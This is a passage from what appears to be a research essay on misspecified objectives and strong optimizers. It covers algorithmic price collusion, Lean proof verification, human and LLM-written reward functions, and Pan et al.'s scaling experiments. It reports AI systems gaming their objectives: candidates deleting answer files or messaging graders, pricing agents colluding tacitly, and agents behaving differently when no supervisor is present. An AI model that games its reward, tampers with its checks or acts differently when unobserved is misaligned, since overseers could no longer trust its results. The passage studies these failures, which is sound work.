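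Neither a larger bonus nor a more accurate test of the same skills can fix this. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can be better than any bonus, even when the employer measures one task well. Another remedy is to divide the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary. Under a bonus, unmeasured tasks are neglected much like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

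Teachers can also raise scores without teaching even the tested skills. In 2003, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched years of test answers from Chicago's public elementary schools for classrooms with two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in scores that disappeared the following year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was an unusual pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a series of consecutive questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either could happen by chance or through good teaching, but the two occurred together much more often than expected by chance.

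Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year, and found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The estimate is a minimum because the method catches clumsy cheating and would probably miss a teacher who changed a few scattered answers or gave pupils a little extra time. The people who understood the scoring best were therefore the least likely to be counted. Still, most classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating even though their scores mattered to the school, and an optimizer pursuing only the score would not have behaved that way.

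### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Competition law relies on a simple mechanism. Sellers choose their own prices, the law forbids them to make agreements, and rivalry is supposed to bring prices down. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 5 if both charge a low one. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 for a week, after which both charge the low price for good. If a payment next week is worth $\delta$ times the same payment now, keeping the price high is at least as profitable when

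$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 15 + \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac12 .$$

Sellers' foresight can work against a designer who wants low prices for customers, because a seller that looks only one week ahead will undercut its rival, while a patient seller that expects retaliation won't.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs would learn this. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price in repeated price competition. The programs could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and the two then gradually returned to the high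 price.

Prices can also stay high without such a clever strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can become permanently locked into high prices, and warns that tests for punishment can miss this. This lock-in may reflect poor learning, since a better program might notice that undercutting would be profitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that whether prices end up competitive depends on the algorithm's design, particularly on whether it also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. So these experiments can't establish that stronger sellers always collude more.

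Some real-market evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations described in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. In places with two competing firms, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The law prohibits agreements, so prices this high are generally lawful if the programs reached them without communicating. The law uses agreement as a proxy for collusion, which worked better for human sellers than it does for software.

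Language models can do the same without a long period of training. Fish and colleagues found that models told to set prices for profit kept them high without any instruction to collude, and that apparently harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models sold several goods and could remember earlier rounds. Without communicating, they divided the market, each concentrating on different products.

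Real markets may be less favourable to collusion than these experiments, most of which use two similar sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when the sellers differ in patience. In the example above, an impatient seller with $\delta = 0.4$ undercuts because it gets about 18.3 from doing so and only 16.7 from keeping the price high. Collusion also becomes harder as the number of sellers grows, both in theory and in experiments with people. A regulator could therefore make the old rule work better by keeping markets varied, without describing every form of collusion in advance, although this would not help much if most sellers used copies of the same model.

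### From participants to machines

The second-price auction solves a narrower problem than writing an objective for a machine. The government in the example already knew that it wanted the licence to go to the company that valued it most. It lacked only information about the companies, and the auction rule gave them a reason to supply it. Someone who forgets to mention salt in a diet program has left out part of the objective itself, which no auction participant could supply.

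Mechanism designers have to accept people's motives, whereas AI developers partly choose what their systems pursue by training them, which should be an advantage. But Holmström and Milgrom's flat salary for a teacher works because the teacher is willing to do unmeasured work without a bonus. An agent that starts with no inclinations and learns only from a reward has no such willingness, and without the reward it would have nothing to pursue. A language model that has already learned from human writing may be more like the teacher. If so, rewarding it too strongly for passing tests could displace good habits.

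One part of Vickrey's proof carries over more directly. Truthful bidding is safe because the winner's bid doesn't affect the price the winner pays, and the auction fails when bidders gain influence over that price by withholding power or scaring off rivals. GenProg's deleted answer files and AlphaEvolve's messages to the guards were failures of this kind, because the candidate being scored could change how the scoring worked. However capable the optimizer is, a developer can prevent some of these failures by keeping the grader and its data out of reach.

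Vickrey's guarantee is much harder to reproduce for software agents. He could cover every possible bid in a few lines because a sealed bid is a single number, and his proof still didn't rule out collusion between bidders. A software agent can take far more kinds of action than a bidder, and its developer would have to know that none of them affects the score in an unintended way. If several agents work together, or one checks another's work, the developer also has to consider whether they could score better by colluding than by doing what each was told.

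## Cases where strong optimizers met objectives that held

Some very strong optimizers have done what their designers asked, though collections of failures leave these cases out. Board games and computer-checked proof are among the clearest examples, because AI systems in both fields have gone beyond what people could do while the objective hardly changed.

### Winning at chess and Go

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its only reward came at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 and lost 6. The reward needed no revision as play improved, because the rules of each game define a win the same way at every level of skill.

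Older chess programs needed a more complicated objective than AlphaZero because they could not search to the end of the game. Their designers had them score positions partly by adding up the pieces, with a queen worth 9 points and a pawn 1. This total is a proxy for winning, and a program that maximized only this total would capture a queen even if that allowed checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero was a more capable optimizer that could learn from the game's result alone, which let its designers write a simpler and better objective.

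AlphaZero's objective held largely because the rules of the game limited it to legal moves. A player with access to the computer's files could also win by editing the board. Even with a sound objective, a program can still play badly. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, and it found a way of encircling stones that KataGo repeatedly misjudged. KataGo's objective correctly counted those games as losses, so the fault was in what KataGo had learned.

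### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can now give an optimizer an objective almost as clear as checkmate by stating a theorem in Lean. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant with a large library of verified mathematics, Mathlib (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A program called the kernel checks that every step of a proposed proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. If the kernel works correctly, any proof it accepts establishes the theorem, however strange the proof is and whoever wrote it. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters.

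The largest test of this arrangement came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. An internal AI model had generated it, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The statement, by contrast, is short. It concerns the points $s$ where a certain function $\zeta$ equals zero:

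$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12 .$$

The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day, after checking four things:

- *The statement is correct.* It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in print 16 months before the proof appeared.
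- *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- *The code proves that statement and not a similar one.* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- *The proof is valid.* Several checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets authors add axioms, so a dishonest author could assume the conclusion. The final checks used an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so the proof could not tamper with the checkers. GenProg's candidates, by contrast, could delete the answer files.

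Stronger search has exposed flaws in the checker, but it has also made a much better check practical. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in Lean's software, including the kernel, and links to two accounts of such flaws from August 2026. A flawed kernel might accept a proof of something false, and a strong enough search could find that proof. Lean's developers responded by shipping four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. A bug in the compiler could still undermine con-leche, so a developer used AI to translate it into a second programming language. A false proof would now have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share a flaw.

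### Stating the theorem correctly

No number of proof checkers can establish whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ whenever $n$ is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false.

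That mistake is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier. For example, the claim that $\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n$ never exceeds 1 is false, since the first three terms add up to about 1.08. But Lean rounds division down when both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so $\frac12$, $\frac13$ and every later term become 0, and the claim becomes true and trivial to prove. An AI system searching for any valid proof would find that one immediately, and every kernel would accept it.

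How hard such errors are to catch depends mostly on how many definitions the statement needs. The Riemann hypothesis needed none beyond Mathlib. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom recently announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

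Xena considers the existence of Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some errors, such as a wrong definition that left a genuine group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof could exist. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be provable, though weaker than the one mathematicians wanted.

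There is little data on how often specifications fail. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, and Xena counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of these (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so the 13% measures how often the words "checked in Lean" could mislead a reader, and is little evidence of how often an AI system exploits a faulty statement. Nobody had systematically compared the other statements with their papers, although Xena had no reason to expect mismatches.

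Checking what a one-line theorem states takes the same effort whether its proof is a page or 17 million lines. The difficulty of checking statements therefore stays roughly constant as proof search gets stronger, as long as people keep asking about familiar objects. It rises when they move on to theorems whose definitions nobody has vetted, and stronger provers make that more likely.

### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem

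People can also misjudge which theorem they want. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ of a fluid change over time:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0 .$$

Here $\nu$ is the fluid's viscosity and $f$ is an outside force such as gravity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who settled whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. Under the official wording, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, anyone trying to prove that flows stay smooth may assume that $f$ is zero, while anyone trying to prove that they can blow up may choose any suitably smooth $f$.

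On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof of blowup, with a version in Lean, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof used a specially constructed outside force. According to the company's account, quoted in a post of the same title by Willison (2026), the search took about 88 hours and the Lean version another 17.

Mathematicians disagreed about whether this was the right problem. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the force a loophole and reports that most experts think of the problem without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepted that the Clay problem was settled but said the most important one was not. Diego Córdoba replied, in effect, that every known fluid is subject to some force, so including one "makes complete sense". Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the approach that OpenAI's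 model completed, so it is hard to call the forced version a trick that only a machine would try. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone. It raised concerns about credit and access to the model, but none about the problem's wording.

Nine days after the announcement, three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a contrived force, so the September proof was not a step towards the unforced result. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, released a proof of blowup with no outside force. According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), their proof follows one of the routes that experts had expected to work, which is to build an approximate solution numerically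 and then prove that an exact one lies nearby.

If mathematicians wanted the unforced problem solved, the prize was misspecified for 26 years, but this did no harm until someone could prove blowup with a force. Even then it did little harm, because the preferred result arrived ten weeks later. Setting $f$ to zero in both halves of the problem would have fixed the mistake, but Córdoba's reply suggests that experts might not have agreed to that beforehand.

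### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Proving the right theorem might still not give mathematicians what they ultimately want. On 3 September, before either proof appeared, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes question would do little for weather forecasting or other direct applications. Tao valued the problem for the advances that work on it could produce, and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would ruin it as a source of such advances.

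A week later, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a general version of the argument in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas until students could learn them. AI companies can now produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, with solved problems as the measure.

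The November results partly fit this description. Tao ranked them by how well people had digested them. A proof about a related set of fluid equations came first because it was readable, and the Navier–Stokes proof, which needed more work, came second. The Riemann proof came last. It existed only in Lean, which had certified that the hypothesis was true, but hardly anyone could yet explain why it was true.

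By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but denies that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. On this view, solving problems is the goal for a large part of the profession, and the declaration wrongly treats it as a proxy for understanding.

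Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, and that standards of understanding have changed before. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but notes that universities have long judged mathematicians by counting their papers. If paper counts are a poor proxy for understanding, they were one before AI companies began to optimize them.

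In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding matters in practice because people who lack it cannot work out what they need to know. If Cohn is right, proofs that nobody understands could eventually make it harder to choose and state the next theorem, which people still have to do when they use a proof checker.

### What the successes have in common

Three features protected these objectives, and failures described earlier lacked at least one of them.

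| Feature | Board games | Computer-checked proof | A failure without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete test: whatever passes is what the designer wanted | A win under the rules | A valid proof of a vetted statement | GenProg's empty list, which counted as sorted |
| Closed domain: the optimizer cannot affect the test | Only legal moves | An exported proof with no runnable code | AlphaEvolve's messages to the guards |
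| Few side effects: nothing else of value changes | The game affects only the board | Truth does not depend on how anyone found it | The appointments target, which reduced advance booking |

The medallists would dispute the last entry for proof, because they think the rush to solve problems harms students and the exchange of ideas. How many side effects an objective has depends on how much of the world its designer is responsible for.

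Nobody seems to have measured what share of real tasks have a complete test, a closed domain and few side effects, but it is probably small. A generous guess would be a few per cent of paid work. Software is the most promising large field, but software developers make up only one or two per cent of the American workforce, and much of what they build has to please users, which no proof can establish. Even a simple component can be awkward to specify. A developer can prove that a file-compression program lets every possible file be recovered exactly, but a program that leaves files unchanged also meets that requirement, so the developer has to measure size as well.

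A larger share of tasks have some part that a complete test could cover, such as the rule that no bus may be in two places at once. Such tests have been rare because they take so much work to build. Langley cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, whose developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Language models can now do much of the proving, so the share of work with a sound test could grow as they improve, but someone would still have to decide what to prove.

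## Experiments on people and models writing reward functions

AlphaZero learned from wins and losses alone, but many learning programs need more guidance. In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* gives the program a number after every step, and the program tries to maximize the total. A reward that comes only with success is often easy to write correctly, but it is hard to learn from because a program that starts by acting at random may never succeed. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*.

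### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

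The course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Moving between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final step to the goal gives 100. A designer might add 3 for each move to the right, and then also subtract 3 for each move to the left.

| | Move right | Move left | Right and back again | Straight to the goal |
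|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus for moving right | 2 | −1 | 1 | 106 |
| Bonus and matching penalty | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the bonus alone, each trip back and forth adds 1 to the reward and leaves the goal available, so delaying arrival always increases the total reward. The matching penalty cancels that gain.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close it is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

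$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later (1 in the example). Over a whole run the potentials in between cancel out. In the example, only the goal's potential minus the starting position's remains, which is 9 for every route from the first position. All routes gain the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, any other change can make a worse behaviour optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

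The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the designer's original objective, including its faults, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that for several common methods, this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates, and a bad choice of potential can slow learning down. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with shaping, though the rewards were less sensitive to how they were scaled. Better learning algorithms sometimes make shaping unnecessary. About 20 years after the circling bicycle, researchers trained a single program to ride a model bicycle to its target without shaping.

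### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience write a reward function. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so calling the group "experts" overstates their experience. They had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

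Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of four situations. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger.

| Situation | Participant's reward | A correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
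| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best plan under the participant's numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the furthest it could be in the smaller of the two grids used. The agent can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty again, which earns about 10 points. It then loses about 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays at the water earns several points in the same time and avoids the risk of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food.

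Of the 30 final rewards, 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, though most of these worked in some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of participants' rewards were valid, compared with only 47% when food and water were in opposite corners. Participants had tried 4.1 different rewards on average, so these weren't first attempts. Booth and colleagues checked each reward by calculating a nearly optimal plan for it, so the 53% failure rate applies to a very strong optimizer, and a weaker learner might not have found the flaws.

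The main cause was that participants judged how good each situation was by itself, whereas the agent maximizes total reward. At some point, 83% of them did this, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up. They also didn't need to invent a reward, because they knew how the researchers would measure success, and every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 when it was. Yet 97% added shaping rewards. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether people can state what they want, because the researchers had already stated it. It does show how easily people spoil a sound objective when they try to help the learner, and they would have no reason to try if the learner needed no help.

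Booth and colleagues also examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They found that 15 of them (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning that it suited one learning algorithm at the expense of others. A participant counted as overfitting if a reward they had discarded did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The test is harsh, because participants submitted a reward and an algorithm together and could reasonably fit one to the other.

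A separate experiment supports the finding, though. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and changed only $\gamma$, from 0.99 to 0.8. The rankings of the rewards under the two values had a correlation of just 0.07. One reward produced about 12,600 steps without hunger during training when $\gamma$ was 0.99 and about 94,300 when it was 0.8. A team that changes its learning algorithm may therefore have to rewrite the reward even if its goal stays the same.

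### Rewards for self-driving cars

Driving has no agreed measure of success for a designer to copy. A good drive involves safety, speed, comfort, fuel and the law, and passengers, pedestrians and regulators weigh these differently. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in depth, and devised eight checks for a reward:

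- Does it reward a way of driving instead of its results, without a safe form of shaping?
- Does it prefer one drive to another that people agree is better?
- Does it accept more risk than people would?
- Does it encourage bad behaviour that agents have learned?
- Does it leave out a result that matters?
- Does it count the same result twice?
- Did the designers adjust it until the agent performed well?
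- Is the published description incomplete?

Most, and often all, of the rewards failed the first three checks. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. For example, they rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane or for overtaking. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

The check on risk needs some arithmetic. Suppose a reward gives 1 for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a crash. If the chance of a crash is $p$, setting out is better than staying parked whenever

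$$(1-p) - 10p > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

The car would set out even with a 9% chance of crashing. A company willing to accept one crash in a million trips would need a penalty of about a million. A penalty of 10 looks severe beside a reward of 1, so a designer could easily miss that it is too small.

Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. The checks don't measure how badly the resulting car drove, and Knox and colleagues admit that deciding what counts as shaping is partly subjective. Still, these rewards were published in respected venues, and according to Booth and colleagues, their authors had all tuned them by trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than these checks,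 and considered it impractical to search by hand for every way a reward might encourage bad behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward's preferences match a person's, but it is only as reliable as the preferences the person reports.

Choosing where to test a reward is also difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) used simulated designers to study which driving scenes expose a faulty reward. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and act cautiously in new ones. This approach would suit the experts whose rewards worked only when the food was close to the water.

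### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives a model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and asks for a batch of reward functions. It trains an agent on each, keeps the reward whose agent scores best on the task, and shows the model how the value of each part of that reward changed during training. The model then writes another batch. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The best led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Most drafts in a batch can fail, as long as one works and Eureka can identify it by its score.

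Reward functions written by language models typically far outperform human-written ones on benchmarks. But most of the systems that generate these rewards choose between them by benchmark score, which is another proxy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such systems. On three of the four sets of robot tasks, the systems that used a score took it from a reward function supplied with the benchmark, so the language model was writing one reward to do well on another that people had already written.

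The comparison used Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards, and nearly every search trained 40 agents. Most systems performed about equally well, and only four of 30 design choices clearly helped. Repeated revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own. Across 40 combinations of system and task, the distance from the benchmark's reward fell significantly in one case and rose in ten. That distance also hardly predicted an agent's score. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that quite different rewards can produce equally successful behaviour, so a designer needn't find one exact formula.

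To see whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which system had produced them. Their ratings of whether the robot had completed its task correlated well with the score for simple arm movements (0.78), but weakly for assistive care (0.36) and humanoid walking or crawling (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid clips earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not only the learning or the language model.

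An odd gait may not matter if the robot gets where it is going, and the two raters agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). A care robot failed more clearly. It scored well for scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Some newer systems replace the score with ratings from a model that is shown the robot's behavior. The researchers built one in which Claude Opus 5 judged still frames from each run, and it outranked most of the published systems that had access to the score. However, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score about twice as much for high-scoring agents as for others, while the human raters' ratings did not get worse for those agents. Such a judge might therefore become less useful as agents improve. The sample was small, and some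 of the disagreement could come from faults in the benchmark rather than in the judge.

The researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as these systems get stronger, unless designers include natural behaviour in the objective or feedback. They did not test this, because they never varied the model that wrote the rewards.

### Error rates and stronger learners

These studies give better error rates than collections of anecdotes because they count successes as well as failures. They also show how long revision takes. The experts tried about four rewards in an hour, while an automated search on the humanoid tasks used about 24 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip. Both figures apply only when someone can score the result, and for driving, producing that score is most of the problem.

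The error rates may not apply to much stronger optimizers. Booth and colleagues could calculate a nearly perfect plan because their grid was tiny and offered few ways to go wrong. A car or a humanoid robot has far more options, and nobody can calculate its best plan, so a reward that seems sound with today's learners could still favour behaviour nobody has seen.

Stronger learning algorithms can also make rewards easier to write. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* deliberately used a modest algorithm for the robot arm, because a stronger one solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. On those tasks, a stronger algorithm would hide the difference between a careful reward and a careless one. On the humanoid tasks, however, it might just make the humanoid hop backwards more reliably.

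## Experiments that strengthen the optimizer and keep the objective fixed

The most direct way to test whether a faulty objective leads to worse results when the optimizer is stronger is to train optimizers of increasing strength on the same objective and measure the intended result separately. That measurement is the hard part, and researchers have mostly relied on simulations, where they can define the intended result themselves, or on a larger model that stands in for human judgment.

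### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues ran the founding study of this kind in 2022, using four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. They defined a true reward for each task and wrote nine faulty versions in total. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on the faulty rewards. The largest network was 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the simulation.

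| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No |
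| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk instead of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

In one of the traffic cases, a network controls a car that has to merge onto a highway from a ramp, and simulated human drivers control the others. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp.

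Keeping a car waiting on the ramp can raise the average speed while making the average journey longer. Suppose that 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second and take about 36 seconds. If it waits, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 28.6 even though one car is standing still. But if it waits five minutes before driving its kilometre, the average journey takes about 48 seconds. Stopping a car requires no skill, so the larger networks' advantage was probably that they learned that stopping it increased the reward.

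Pan and colleagues also strengthened the optimizer in other ways. When they let a network control a car's acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same. When more virus testing gave the network running the COVID-19 response better information, the true reward fell slightly. A proxy can also hold up under one kind of increase in capability and fail under another. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

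### What separated harmful rewards from harmless ones

Four of the nine rewards included the right terms but weighted them wrongly, and only one of those did harm. The other five measured the wrong thing or covered too narrow an area, and four of them did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish a firm rule, and a bad enough weighting could presumably ruin any reward.

It also mattered whether the skill that raised the proxy served the real goal. In Riverraid, one reward encouraged the plane to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and so passed more checkpoints, which earn points. (Some networks found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.)

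The researchers compared proxy and true reward over 30 runs for each network, and the correlation between them only partly predicted which proxies would cause trouble. Pairs with a very high correlation caused none, and average speed, the only proxy that correlated negatively with the true reward, caused the most. But networks also exploited several proxies whose correlation with the true reward was lower but still clearly positive. The correlation was also higher early in training than at the end, so a designer who checked it early would have been too optimistic.

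The count of five harmful rewards depends on the choice of true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It failed only because the true reward also counted the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see a reason for them. The larger insulin networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Some officials and patients would prefer those results. The traffic failures are harder to defend because they left cars waiting on a ramp indefinitely.

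The sudden shifts make such failures hard to predict from smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the failures by comparing each network's actions with those of a smaller network that people had approved. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the best detector scored 89% on one of the five tasks, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

### Language models on small grids

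Those networks had learned only from the simulation. A language model has already learned something about what people usually want, which could make a faulty reward less harmful. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested this by converting a 2017 set of small grid puzzles into text. Several puzzles have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

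In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a tile that the agent should always avoid, but the agent loses points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn them by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

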